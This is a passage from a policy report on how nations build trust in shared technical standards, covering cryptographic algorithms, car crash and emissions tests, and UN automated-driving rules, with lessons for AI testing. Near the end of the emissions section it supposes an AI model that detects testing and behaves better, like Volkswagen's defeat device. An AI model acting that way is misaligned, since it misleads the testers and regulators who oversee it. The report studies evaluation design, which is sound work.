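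Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a conference in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST (2013) immediately advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its software. NIST (2014) dropped the algorithm from the draft of a new edition, citing both its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm." The final edition came out in June 2015.

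No outsider has proved that the NSA kept d. Richard George, a former technical director there, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator only for its own use and had told NIST to let others pick their own constants. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification clause, the instruction to Johnson or the reported payment.

### The vote against Simon and Speck

In 2013, the year of the Snowden reports, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices. The American delegation proposed them to ISO in 2014. The NSA explained that this was so the Defense Department could buy secure equipment on the commercial market. In the first comments, Russia and the United States supported the ciphers while Germany and Norway opposed them, a split that did not follow the usual alliances.

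Most of the objections concerned what the designers would not explain. A cipher of this kind scrambles a message in repeated rounds, and its security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack does not reach. The NSA put the margin at around 30 percent on average and never below 25. Delegates calculated at most 18 percent for Speck from the agency's own figures. Delegates had been asking for a full account of the design since 2015, and the one they received in 2017 mostly cited attacks that academics had already published. NSA employees also edited the draft standard, so the designers decided how to answer complaints about their own ciphers. Delegates recall that when Dual EC came up, an NSA colleague replied that the agency had apologized for it and that it was time to move on.

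A draft could go forward if two thirds of the countries voting yes or no approved it.

| Ballot | Approve | Disapprove | Share approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Second, later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Third, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

In the first ballot another 26 countries abstained, many of them probably because they had nobody able to judge the ciphers. The second ballot met the threshold for approval, but the committee found that sustained opposition remained, partly because the editors refused to say whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks. In Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to hold another ballot, and four abstained. The committee stated that the vote was not a judgment on the ciphers' security.

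In reply, NSA attested that it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers, and that it had certified some versions for its own national security systems. The certification is some evidence that NSA knew of no weakness, since an agency seldom protects its own secrets with a cipher it knows to be weak. But other countries could not check either statement. Nobody had published an attack on the full ciphers, so the committee may well have rejected sound designs because of what their authors had done before.

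A few months later, the ciphers entered ISO standards through a different subcommittee, which deals with barcodes and tags. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announces that in November 2018 ISO published standards for using them in radio tags. The subcommittee confirmed the Simon standard in 2024.

### WAPI and the law of trade barriers

China had earlier been the distrusted author. In December 2003 its government announced that all wireless network equipment sold in the country must use a Chinese security standard called WAPI instead of Wi-Fi's built-in security. According to *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005), foreign firms could get the technology only by partnering with one of about two dozen Chinese companies the government had picked.

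China had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) two years before, which bound it to the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement lets governments set mandatory product rules for reasons including national security. It also forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary or treat foreign goods worse than domestic ones. Governments must base their rules on an international standard where one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose.

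China had a respectable argument on that last point. Researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original encryption in 2001, so Beijing could call the international standard ineffective. The forced partnerships were much harder to defend, because they did nothing for security and would have exposed foreign firms' designs to Chinese competitors. Cromer also found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than the international standard. After American protests, China postponed the rule indefinitely in 2004, and no WTO panel decided the question.

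Both sides then went to ISO. China proposed WAPI, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the American-based body behind Wi-Fi, proposed 802.11i, a new version with repaired encryption. ISO approval mattered partly for legal reasons. The trade agreement presumes that a security rule is not an unnecessary obstacle if it follows an international standard, and China's mandate would have gained that presumption if ISO had adopted WAPI. Government Technology reports that the Chinese delegation walked out of a meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, alleging that the IEEE was breaking ISO's rules. ISO then held parallel votes on the two proposals.

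In the ISO vote of March 2006, 802.11i won 86 percent support and WAPI 22 percent, according to InformationWeek. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* gives WAPI the support of eight of 25 members. Wi-Fi was already widespread, and China had published WAPI's cipher only that January, while the vote was under way. The Chinese group behind WAPI appealed, claiming to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO's members, but ISO let the result stand.

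China had softened its policy before the votes came in. *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)* reports that in January 2006 China said it would promote WAPI at home where security was an issue and would license foreign companies directly.

The cipher did better than the standard built around it. In 2021 ISO added it, under the name SM4, to its catalogue of encryption algorithms, which also includes AES. By then foreign cryptographers had been free to attack it for fifteen years, and nobody outside China was required to use it.

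### One rulebook for modules, two lists of algorithms

Governments regulate cryptographic modules as well as algorithms. A module is the chip, card or software that stores keys and does the encrypting. ISO/IEC 19790 sets requirements for modules at four levels of security. At the higher levels, for example, a device must erase its keys when someone opens the case.

The standard grew out of an American one. The current American rule, FIPS 140-3, adopts its 2012 edition, and China's industry standard GM/T 0028 draws on the same text. China had less reason to fear a trick in this standard, because an engineer can pry open a device's case and check whether the keys have been erased.

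ISO/IEC 19790 lets each national authority replace the standard's list of approved algorithms, and both governments do so. ICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a presentation by the Chinese institute in charge of commercial cryptography standards, lists the Chinese algorithms with their ISO numbers.

| Task | A US-approved algorithm | Chinese algorithm | ISO/IEC standard containing the Chinese one |
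|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data in blocks | AES | SM4 | 18033-3, amended 2021 |
| Encrypting a stream of data | AES in a streaming mode | ZUC | 18033-4, amended 2020 |
| Fingerprinting a file (hashing) | SHA-256 | SM3 | 10118-3, 2018 |
| Signing a document | ECDSA | SM2 | 14888-3, 2018 |

Neither country accepts the other's certificates. A company that sells a payment terminal in both markets has to meet nearly the same tamper requirements twice, once with AES and once with SM4. This duplication is wasteful but tolerable, because a device can support both ciphers and two computers can agree which to use when they connect. ISO avoids disputes by listing everyone's algorithms, so an ISO listing does not mean that any particular government trusts the cipher.

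The ISO numbers may also matter in trade law. Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard on Cryptographic Application in Automobile Opens for Public Comments* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for cryptography in cars. In November another Chinese committee released draft requirements for critical infrastructure such as energy, transport and finance. If China makes its own algorithms compulsory in cars, foreign carmakers will face a choice similar to the one Wi-Fi makers faced in 2003. But Beijing will have a stronger legal defence this time, because it can point to an international standard for each cipher.

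### Two contests for post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most computers now use to exchange keys and sign documents. Both countries are replacing these methods with post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist such a machine, and are choosing the algorithms through open contests.

NIST received 82 designs in 2017 and admitted 69 to its first round. It published its first standards in 2024, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Researchers in China took part. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of ML-KEM.

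China nevertheless launched its own contest in February 2025. The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* reports that outside experts suggested China feared American back doors and wanted to rely less on foreign technology. China also has a technical reason. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Their lattices have extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller but might also help an attacker. Quantum Zeitgeist's *China Forecasts National Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* reports that Chinese researchers have concentrated on lattices without that structure. NIST has a similar worry and is running a further contest, mainly for signatures that avoid structured lattices. It had cut the field from 40 candidates to nine by May 2026.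 HAWK, the only lattice design among the nine, has since dropped out because new analysis reduced its security margin.

Foreign cryptographers first asked about China's procedure. After *China has just released Announcement on Launching the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms* (Guilin Wang, 2025) appeared on NIST's mailing list, the cryptographer John Mattsson asked whether China would hold public discussions and publish the comments it received. ICCS has since promised mailing lists for public review and a status report after each round. In the Chinese text of its slides, ICCS also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, though the English text beside it omits this. NIST modified its winners too, but it published drafts of the changes for comment.

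In September 2026 China released 119 cryptographic proposals for anyone to attack. Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026) reports that researchers posted 104 findings within three days and broke five designs outright on the second day. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports 556 findings after two months. Researchers credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 of these weaknesses, 25 of them critical. The contest benefited even when a candidate did badly, because the flaws came out before anyone depended on the designs.

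AI has also brought back a problem from the days of DES. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose researchers found the weaknesses, said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies are withholding their methods, which protects people who have not yet switched.

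Outsiders therefore have to guess at the NSA's reasons. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) describes a cryptographer who read the NSA's list of algorithms to look for and inferred that a widely used family of elliptic curves is probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The security firm Bitsight read the same list as an inventory checklist. A foreign government that remembers Dual EC also has to consider that the NSA may want people to switch algorithms for reasons of its own.

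Users can limit how much they rely on anyone's assurance that an algorithm is secure. Current browsers combine an older key exchange with ML-KEM, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the connection. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes readiness as the ability to swap algorithms quickly rather than faith in any one of them.

### How much openness and choice explain

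The cases only partly support the view that an open process and the freedom to choose algorithms did more for trust than careful technical wording did.

DES does not fit well with the idea that standards fail when people mistrust their designers. Its designers hid the reasons for their design choices, and critics pointed this out from the start, but banks around the world used it for two decades because they had few serious alternatives. The governments that rejected Simon, Speck and WAPI could act on their suspicion because they already had AES and Wi-Fi.

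Dual EC had a public workshop, a published draft and a comment period, and outsiders found its faults. But they could not make NIST act on them, so NIST took seven years to advise against the algorithm and nine to remove it from the standard. The countries that doubted Simon and Speck had votes, so they could block the ciphers. Openness seems to protect people only when those who find a problem can also block the result. Wording mattered as well. A requirement to generate Q in a way that others could verify would probably have closed the back door, and the clause on certificates helped to keep it open. An open process brings in more people to check such wording.

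SM4 is the best evidence for the optimistic reading, because the cipher failed to win acceptance as part of a compulsory package but succeeded once it was public and optional. However, China's influence in ISO also grew a lot between 2006 and 2021, which may have mattered as much.

AI testers would find both conditions harder to meet. A good cipher stays secure after publication, but a developer who has seen the questions in an AI test can train a model to pass it. Some questions about weapons are also dangerous to publish. Testers could publish how they choose harms, write questions and compute scores while keeping the questions secret, much as cryptographers publish the algorithm and hide the key. The secret questions would still attract suspicion, as the tables in DES did.

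Letting each country choose its own standard is also riskier for AI tests than for ciphers, because a weak cipher mainly endangers the secrets of the country that picks it, while an easy test for dangerous AI endangers other countries too. Rival countries could borrow the browsers' solution by running both countries' tests on each model and requiring safeguards if either test reveals a danger. Neither country would then have to trust the other's test design, but each would still need to know that the tester had examined the right model.

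## Crash and exhaust tests for cars

Car testing should be close to a best case for shared specifications, because regulators have spent decades agreeing on how to crash cars and sample their exhaust, and anyone who doubts a result can buy the car and test it again. Even so, governments designed their crash tests around different ideas of whom to protect, and manufacturers learned to pass the exhaust test with cars that polluted heavily on the road.

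### Two agreements on car rules

Governments negotiate international car rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva. IGARR's *FAQ about UN ECE* lists three agreements behind the forum's work, two of which, from 1958 and 1998, cover the design of new cars.

Under the 1958 Agreement, countries recognize each other's approvals. If Germany approves a headlamp under a UN regulation that Japan also applies, Japan must allow it onto the market without testing it again. The agreement began in Europe. *The 58 Agreement* (2015), a guide from OICA, the world federation of carmakers, explains that members revised it in 1995 to attract countries such as Japan, South Africa and Australia. Members don't always honor it. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, records a complaint by European tire makers about extra requirements, which led the forum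 to remind members of their duty to accept approvals.

The 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China, requires less. Its members agree on global technical regulations by consensus. A member that votes for a regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but may still decide not to adopt it, and no member has to accept another country's approvals. Members can also nominate their national rules as models, which stay on a list for five years, or longer if the forum renews them, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

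The main reason there are two agreements is that governments check cars in different ways. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each new model before anyone can sell it, and the approval is valid in every member state. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some of the cars, tests them, and can order a recall. The American government therefore issues no safety approvals for other countries to recognize. Since its revision, the 1958 Agreement has allowed self-certification as an alternative, but if the United States joined, it would still have to admit cars that foreign officials had approved under UN rules.

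A test procedure can move from one agreement to the other. The forum first issued the current laboratory test for exhaust and fuel consumption as a global technical regulation, which the EU had to write into its own law. It later issued a version under the 1958 Agreement, which EU law can simply refer to (Dornoff, *Euro 6e*, 2022). The harmonized text still contains two sets of regional requirements. The EU uses the set based on its own four-phase driving cycle (European Commission, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443*, 2023).

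The 1998 Agreement is the more realistic model for US and Chinese AI tests, because neither country would have to trust the other's certificates. But each would have to repeat the other's tests, and could decline to adopt a test it had voted for.

### The head injury criterion

In a frontal crash test, engineers drive a car into a barrier with a dummy in the seat and record how sharply the dummy's head slows down. They want to know how badly a person would have been hurt, which no instrument can measure. In the 1960s, researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit used cadavers and animals to estimate what a head can withstand, and found that it survives a hard blow better if the blow is short. Engineers turned their results into the head injury criterion, or HIC:

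HIC = the maximum, over all t₁ and t₂, of (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time window, in seconds, and A is the average acceleration of the head during that window, in multiples of gravity (g). A computer tries every window up to a permitted length and keeps the highest score. Doubling the duration of a steady blow doubles the score, if the blow still fits within the longest permitted window, but doubling the acceleration multiplies it by about 5.7.

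Suppose the head undergoes a steady 78 g for 15 milliseconds, which is enough to stop it from about 41 km/h. The score is

0.015 × 78^2.5 ≈ 806.

American rules used to allow a score of up to 1,000, measured over windows of up to 36 milliseconds. *Head Injury Criterion*, a short review, reports that in 2000 NHTSA cut the window to 15 milliseconds and set a limit of 700 for the dummy representing an average man. The UN regulation on frontal crashes still allows 1,000, so the same blow can fail in the United States and pass in Europe.

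The American limit looks stricter, but that depends on the blow, because the window shrank too. A longer and gentler pulse gives the opposite result:

| Steady blow to the head | Score with a 15 ms window | US limit of 700 | Score with a 36 ms window | Limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 g for 15 ms | 806 | fails | 806 | passes |
| 60 g for 36 ms | 418 | passes | 1,004 | fails |

A score of 1,000 doesn't mark the point where injury begins. The review gives a formula for the risk,

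Φ((ln HIC − μ) / σ),

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given value. With a 36-millisecond window, μ is 6.964 and σ is 0.847 for a moderate or worse head injury. A car that scores exactly 1,000 thus exposes its occupant to a risk of about 47 percent. For a severe or worse injury, μ is 7.656 and σ is 0.606, and the risk is about 11 percent.

HIC also does not account for how fast the head rotates, which can injure the brain even when the skull stays intact. The UBC Wiki calls this one of the biggest concerns about HIC. Researchers have proposed a second measure, BrIC, based on rotation. In one set of crash tests, the estimated risk of serious head injury was between 0 and 22 percent using HIC and between 3 and 85 percent using BrIC. The BrIC estimates were well above the injury rates in similar real crashes, so regulators could not simply switch to BrIC.

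### Whose body, and with what belt

The standard dummy for frontal crashes, the Hybrid III, represents an American man of average size, about 1.75 meters tall and 78 kilograms. Its head is a padded aluminum shell that doesn't bend as a skull does. Carmakers tune belts and air bags to the dummies they must use in tests, so people of other shapes may get less protection. Studies of real crashes have found that women are more likely than men to be injured in comparable frontal collisions, although the gap is smaller in newer cars. The American rule of 2000 added a dummy of a very small woman, about 1.5 meters tall, but not one of an average woman. Researchers who reuse the test data are also limited to the bodies the dummies represent. *Predicting Head Injury Criterion in Real-World Frontal Impacts* (2025), for example, presents a method based on readings from the average male dummy in the driver's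 seat.

American tests, unlike European ones, also include some dummies that wear no seat belt. In the early 1980s only about one American in seven buckled up, and seat-belt laws were left to the states. Federal regulators wanted cars to protect people automatically. In 1984 the Transportation Department offered to drop its requirement for automatic protection if states with two thirds of the population passed adequate belt laws, which shows how openly political the test was at the time. Too few states did so, and carmakers had to show that a car could protect an unbelted man in a crash at 30 miles per hour.

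An air bag that stops an unbelted man at that speed has to inflate with great force. Between 1990 and 2008, air bags killed nearly 300 people in the United States in crashes they might otherwise have survived. Most of the dead were children, and many were unbelted or badly restrained. In 1997 NHTSA let carmakers use weaker air bags, and its 2000 rule lowered the top speed of the unbelted test to 25 miles per hour and added tests to protect children and small women.

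More than 90 percent of Americans in front seats now wear belts, but about half of the car occupants who die in crashes were not wearing one, so the unbelted test still covers people at high risk. The UN test assumes that everyone obeys the belt law. Better crash data could show how many people each approach saves and how many it kills, but not how much danger a regulator should be allowed to impose on a belted child to protect an adult who won't wear a belt. Someone who reads only the limit of 700 would not learn that regulators made that choice.

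### How Volkswagen passed the exhaust test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. For about 25 years, European authorities measured these emissions on the New European Driving Cycle, a laboratory test in which a car runs on rollers for 20 minutes at an average of 34 km/h. Every car followed the same speed pattern at a controlled temperature, so the results were easy to compare and engineers knew exactly what to prepare for.

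Much of this preparation was legal. Manufacturers could adjust the brakes, raise the tire pressure or disconnect the alternator before the test. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), average carbon dioxide emissions from new cars fell by almost 31 percent in official tests between 2001 and 2016, but by only about 9 percent on the road. This gap is a clear case of Goodhart's law and could arise without fraud.

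Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers. The software ran the exhaust controls at full strength during the test and turned them down on the road. Regulators call such software a defeat device, and Volkswagen eventually admitted to installing it in 11 million cars.

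The company was caught partly by luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, knew that diesels in Europe emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. It expected the American versions to be cleaner, because American limits were tighter, and hoped to cite them as an example. It hired researchers at West Virginia University to check. One of them, Thiruvengadam (2019), recalls that the team asked for about $194,000, received about $69,000, and benefited from a good deal of "serendipity."

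For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars around California with a portable emissions measurement system in each. The ICCT adds that they also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two on rollers at a state laboratory. Those two, both Volkswagens, passed in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the American limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road test was not impossible to pass.

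The researchers had found the gap but not the software behind it. California's regulators spent more than a year retesting cars and questioning the company before it confessed in September 2015. The American government lets carmakers certify crash safety themselves, but it requires a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before anyone sells a car with a new type of engine. Regulators used this requirement to press the company, threatening to withhold the certificates for the next year's diesels.

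Approval before sale had not prevented the fraud in either the United States or Europe. European authorities had even less reason to look for it, since every member state had to accept approvals granted by the others, and a country that was strict with its own carmakers could lose business to one that wasn't. The Commission's own scientists reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011, and ICCT (2014) found strong evidence of it in recent European and American diesels. After the scandal, several governments retested cars from many makers and found that almost all recent diesels exceeded the NOx limits on the road, sometimes more than tenfold. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and a $1.45 billion civil penalty in the United States. By early 2019, no EU member state had fined any manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, though some had used other laws.

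AI testers have a similar problem if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The West Virginia team got around this by measuring ordinary use, which required only a car and a road. Outsiders generally need the owner's permission to observe an AI model in ordinary use.

### The conformity factor

Before the scandal broke, the EU was already preparing a road test that would use portable instruments like those in California. Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so regulators had a fair technical reason to let a diesel car's reading exceed the limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer. They expressed the size of this allowance as a conformity factor, which they multiply by the limit.

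The Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated the extra uncertainty in its *Preliminary Uncertainty assessment* of October 1, 2015. The instruments' basic inaccuracy added about 7 percent. Signals that were slightly out of step might add up to 3 percent, and an analyzer that drifted during the drive up to 20. The total was at most 30 percent, which would justify a factor of 1.3. The Centre also pointed out that a single drive covers only some of the permitted conditions, so a dirty car might pass by chance, and that regulators could lower the factor to allow for this uncertainty.

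Officials from the member states voted four weeks later. The European Commission's *Final minutes of the 51st meeting* (2015) record what each state asked for. The Commission proposed one factor for the first years and a lower one afterwards, and most governments that named numbers wanted higher factors. The table lists some of the positions, with the resulting limit for diesel cars in milligrams per kilometer.

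| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.4 (112 mg) | 1.18 (94 mg) |
| Commission | 1.6 (128 mg) | 1.2 (96 mg) |
| Spain | 2.3 (184 mg) | 1.6 (128 mg) |
| Romania | 2.8 (224 mg) | 1.8 (144 mg) |
| Adopted | 2.1 (168 mg) | 1.5 (120 mg) |

Denmark and Romania would hardly have been this far apart if the delegates had been arguing only about the accuracy of an instrument. Several delegates spoke openly about what industry could manage. The chairman first offered a factor of 2.1 followed by one of 1.5, which most states found too strict. The Commission then offered 2.1 followed by 1.0 with a "measurement tolerance" of 0.5, which also adds up to 1.5, and the states accepted. The new wording probably made the deal easier to defend, but the Commission also added a clause to keep manufacturers' emission control strategies confidential and restored a provision that could later adjust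 results for driving conditions.

In the preamble to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), the European Commission explained that two steps would let manufacturers "gradually adapt" and that only the margin in the second step reflected the uncertainty of portable instruments. But both steps used the same kind of multiplier, so a reader who saw "conformity factor 2.1" could easily take it for a technical correction. In February 2016 the European Parliament let the factors stand by only 323 votes to 317.

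### Three cities go to court

Paris, Brussels and Madrid wanted to keep polluting cars off their streets, and feared that EU law would stop them from restricting any car that had passed the new road test. They sued the Commission, arguing that elected lawmakers had set the limit at 80 and that the Commission could write test procedures but not raise the limit.

The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts involved, agreed in December 2018. It explained in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) that the limits were an essential part of the law and applied on the road as well as in the laboratory. It held that even if technical constraints justified some adjustment, the difference was too large for anyone to tell whether a car met the legal standard. The court annulled the factors but kept them in force for a transitional period, which an appeal later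 extended.

The Commission then asked lawmakers to restore the factors by ordinary legislation, which brought the dispute back into the open. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate, Member States want to maintain control of conformity factor* reports that in December 2019 the member states backed a factor of 1.43 and insisted that decisions about it stay "within the political realm." In September 2020 Parliament voted 485 to 169 to amend the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)* (2020). Its position would have ended the factor by September 30, 2022. The member states replied that portable instruments were still too inaccurate. DieselNet's *EU* guide to road testing reports that the two sides had reached no agreement by April 2021.

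Germany, Hungary and the Commission had meanwhile appealed, and in January 2022 the cities lost. The higher court held in *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022) that the factors did not directly concern the cities, so they had no right to bring the case. It said the EU rules govern which cars companies may sell and leave cities free to restrict where people drive them, which was the power the cities had sued to protect. The court did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to let a car emit 168 milligrams under a limit of 80.

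### Uncertainty or a weaker limit

Most of the first factor weakened the limit rather than allowing for measurement error. In 2015 the Joint Research Centre expected portable instruments to read at most 30 percent too high. Even with an error that large, a car measured at 168 milligrams would actually emit about 129, still some 60 percent over the limit.

The second factor is harder to judge. Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018), in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty*, defend the margin of 0.5 as a conservative estimate, because the first study had covered only engines of up to 3 liters and had assumed gradual drift, and larger engines or sudden drift could produce bigger errors. They all worked for the Commission and were defending their employer's rule, but the argument itself is sound. Using data from 2017, they calculated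 a margin of between 0.24 and 0.43. Regulators adopted the top of that range, replacing the factor of 1.5 with 1.43 before it took effect.

Choosing the top of the range also set a decision rule. The group added up the possible errors so that no car would fail because of a faulty reading. This approach is called guarded rejection, and police use it with speeding drivers. Here, it puts the risk of measurement error on people who breathe the exhaust. Regulators could have used the same figures to require a reading safely below 80.

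In July 2022, six months after the cities' defeat, the member states cut the factor to 1.10, which allows 88 milligrams. The new factor applied to new models from September 2023. The member states also changed how testers calculate the result and renamed the factor "PEMS margin," after the portable emissions measurement system. That name fits 1.10 much better than it would have fitted 2.1. Dornoff traces the cut to the 2018 judgment and to further work by the Joint Research Centre.

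Even the weak limit cut emissions substantially. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on sale in Germany had met the 168-milligram limit on the road, while earlier diesels built to the same 80-milligram standard had averaged about 450. The European Court of Auditors found that the gain could have been greater under the 128-milligram limit the Commission originally proposed. But a stricter proposal might have failed in committee and delayed the test, so the inflated factor may have been necessary to get a road test at all. Voters could have judged that compromise more easily if regulators had called it a temporary limit of 168 milligrams.

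### Testing cars after sale

Carmakers can still design for the road test. It excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7°C, and the auditors warned that emissions might stay high outside the permitted conditions. Until the latest revision, cars could also emit 60 percent more NOx during the test when the air was between 30 and 35°C, which is common on summer afternoons in much of Spain.

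For plug-in hybrids, an assumption about drivers affected the official result more than any instrument did. Testers measure carbon dioxide once with the battery in use and once with it empty, then weight the two results by how much people are assumed to drive on electricity. The early formula assumed that drivers charge often. Dornoff calculates that the same BMW hybrid has an official figure of about 45 grams per kilometer under that formula, 96 under the version for new models from 2025, and 122 under the version planned for 2027.

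Regulators have responded by relying less on a single test before sale. National authorities now have to check cars already on the road, and the Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and fine manufacturers. Independent groups can also run official checks, and the manufacturer faces the same remedies for a violation whether they or the approving authority found it. New models must signal when they switch to a special emission mode, so a tester can tell whether an approved exception explains a high reading.

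The auditors warned that the high cost of the tests could limit independent checks, although the study that led to Volkswagen's exposure received only about $69,000.

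## United Nations rules for automated driving

Regulators of automated cars have to judge how well the software drives, in addition to crash safety and exhaust emissions. The UN rules for automated driving are the closest precedent for a shared AI test, because the product is an AI system and American, Chinese, European and Japanese officials drafted the rules together, in the same Geneva forum that handles the crash and exhaust rules. The forum's first automated-driving rules, for cars that follow a lane on the motorway, defined safe driving partly through a formula. Its 2026 rules for automated driving in general rely mainly on the manufacturer's own argument that the car is safe, which officials then examine.

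### A careful driver made of numbers

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 under the 1958 Agreement. Members of the agreement, which do not include the United States or China, accept one another's approvals. The regulation covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake for long periods while the person in the driver's seat does something else but stays ready to take over. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The first version capped their speed at 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h in 2023.

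*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires that an automated driving system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable." Almost any collision is preventable if the car drives slowly enough, so the drafters needed a standard of comparison. They chose a "competent and careful" human driver, which an annex represents as a computer model.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) describe the model in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. When a slower car in the next lane moves over in front, the model driver ignores it until it is more than 37.5 centimeters from the center of the lane it is leaving. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², an emergency stop.

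If the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the other car 60, the gap between them closes at 11.1 meters per second. To avoid a collision, the model driver has to lose all of that closing speed before the gap runs out. The gap needed when the driver first notices the other car is approximately

v × (t + r/2) + v² / (2a),

where v is the closing speed, t the total reaction time of 1.15 seconds, r the 0.6 seconds in which the braking builds up, and a the full braking of 7.6 m/s². This gives

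11.1 × 1.45 + 11.1² / 15.2 ≈ 24 meters.

If the gap is 25 meters, the model driver stops in time, so a collision counts as preventable and the automated system should have avoided it. At 22 meters, the model driver also crashes, so the system only has to make the crash less severe. The table adds two hypothetical drivers slightly less capable than the model driver.

| Assumed driver | Reaction time | Full braking | Gap needed | Collision after a 25 m gap |
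|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 model | 1.15 s | 7.6 m/s² | 24 m | preventable |
| Brakes more gently | 1.15 s | 6.0 m/s² | 26 m | unpreventable |
| Reacts half a second later | 1.65 s | 7.6 m/s² | 30 m | unpreventable |

If the hypothetical driver is assumed to have slower reactions, the rules therefore excuse more crashes. Setting the reaction time determines how much danger other people on the road must accept, even though it looks like a fact about human reflexes.

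Under the 2-second condition, a high-speed crash can count as unpreventable however early the other car became visible. Suppose a car doing 30 km/h pulls out of a queue in front of an automated car doing 130 km/h. The model driver would need to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the collision to avoid it, but waits until 2 seconds before. A careful person, though, would have slowed down on seeing the queue. The regulation separately requires the system to anticipate such risks, and its annex offers a second model that brakes earlier and in proportion to the danger.

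Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded by American volunteers' cars, all caused by another car cutting in. They replaced the real driver's braking in each event with a model's response. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three events. The second braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison favors the human drivers, since every near-crash is a crash that somebody avoided, and the sample left out distracted drivers. But the two models behaved very differently even though the regulation offers both as guidance on the same careful driver, and it gives no reasons for the first model's figures.

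*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) suggests simulating many variations of a situation and calculating how often a skilled driver would avoid the crash. This would give a probability instead of a strict cutoff, but someone would still have to decide how high the probability must be for a crash to count as preventable.

### The votes of June 2026

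On June 24, 2026, the forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which covers automated driving in general, including cars with nobody ready to take over. It falls under the 1998 Agreement, which does not require members to accept one another's approvals. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) list twelve votes in favor, from Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, and nobody voted against.

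Six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, Britain and the United States, had led the drafting. Officials from the two rivals, China and the United States, each credited their own side. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry said China had led the drafting of the core contents. The American delegate thanked an American carmakers' association for its leadership. Neither government had much reason to fear that the other would cheat, because an unsafe robotaxi mainly endangers people in the country that allows it on the road.

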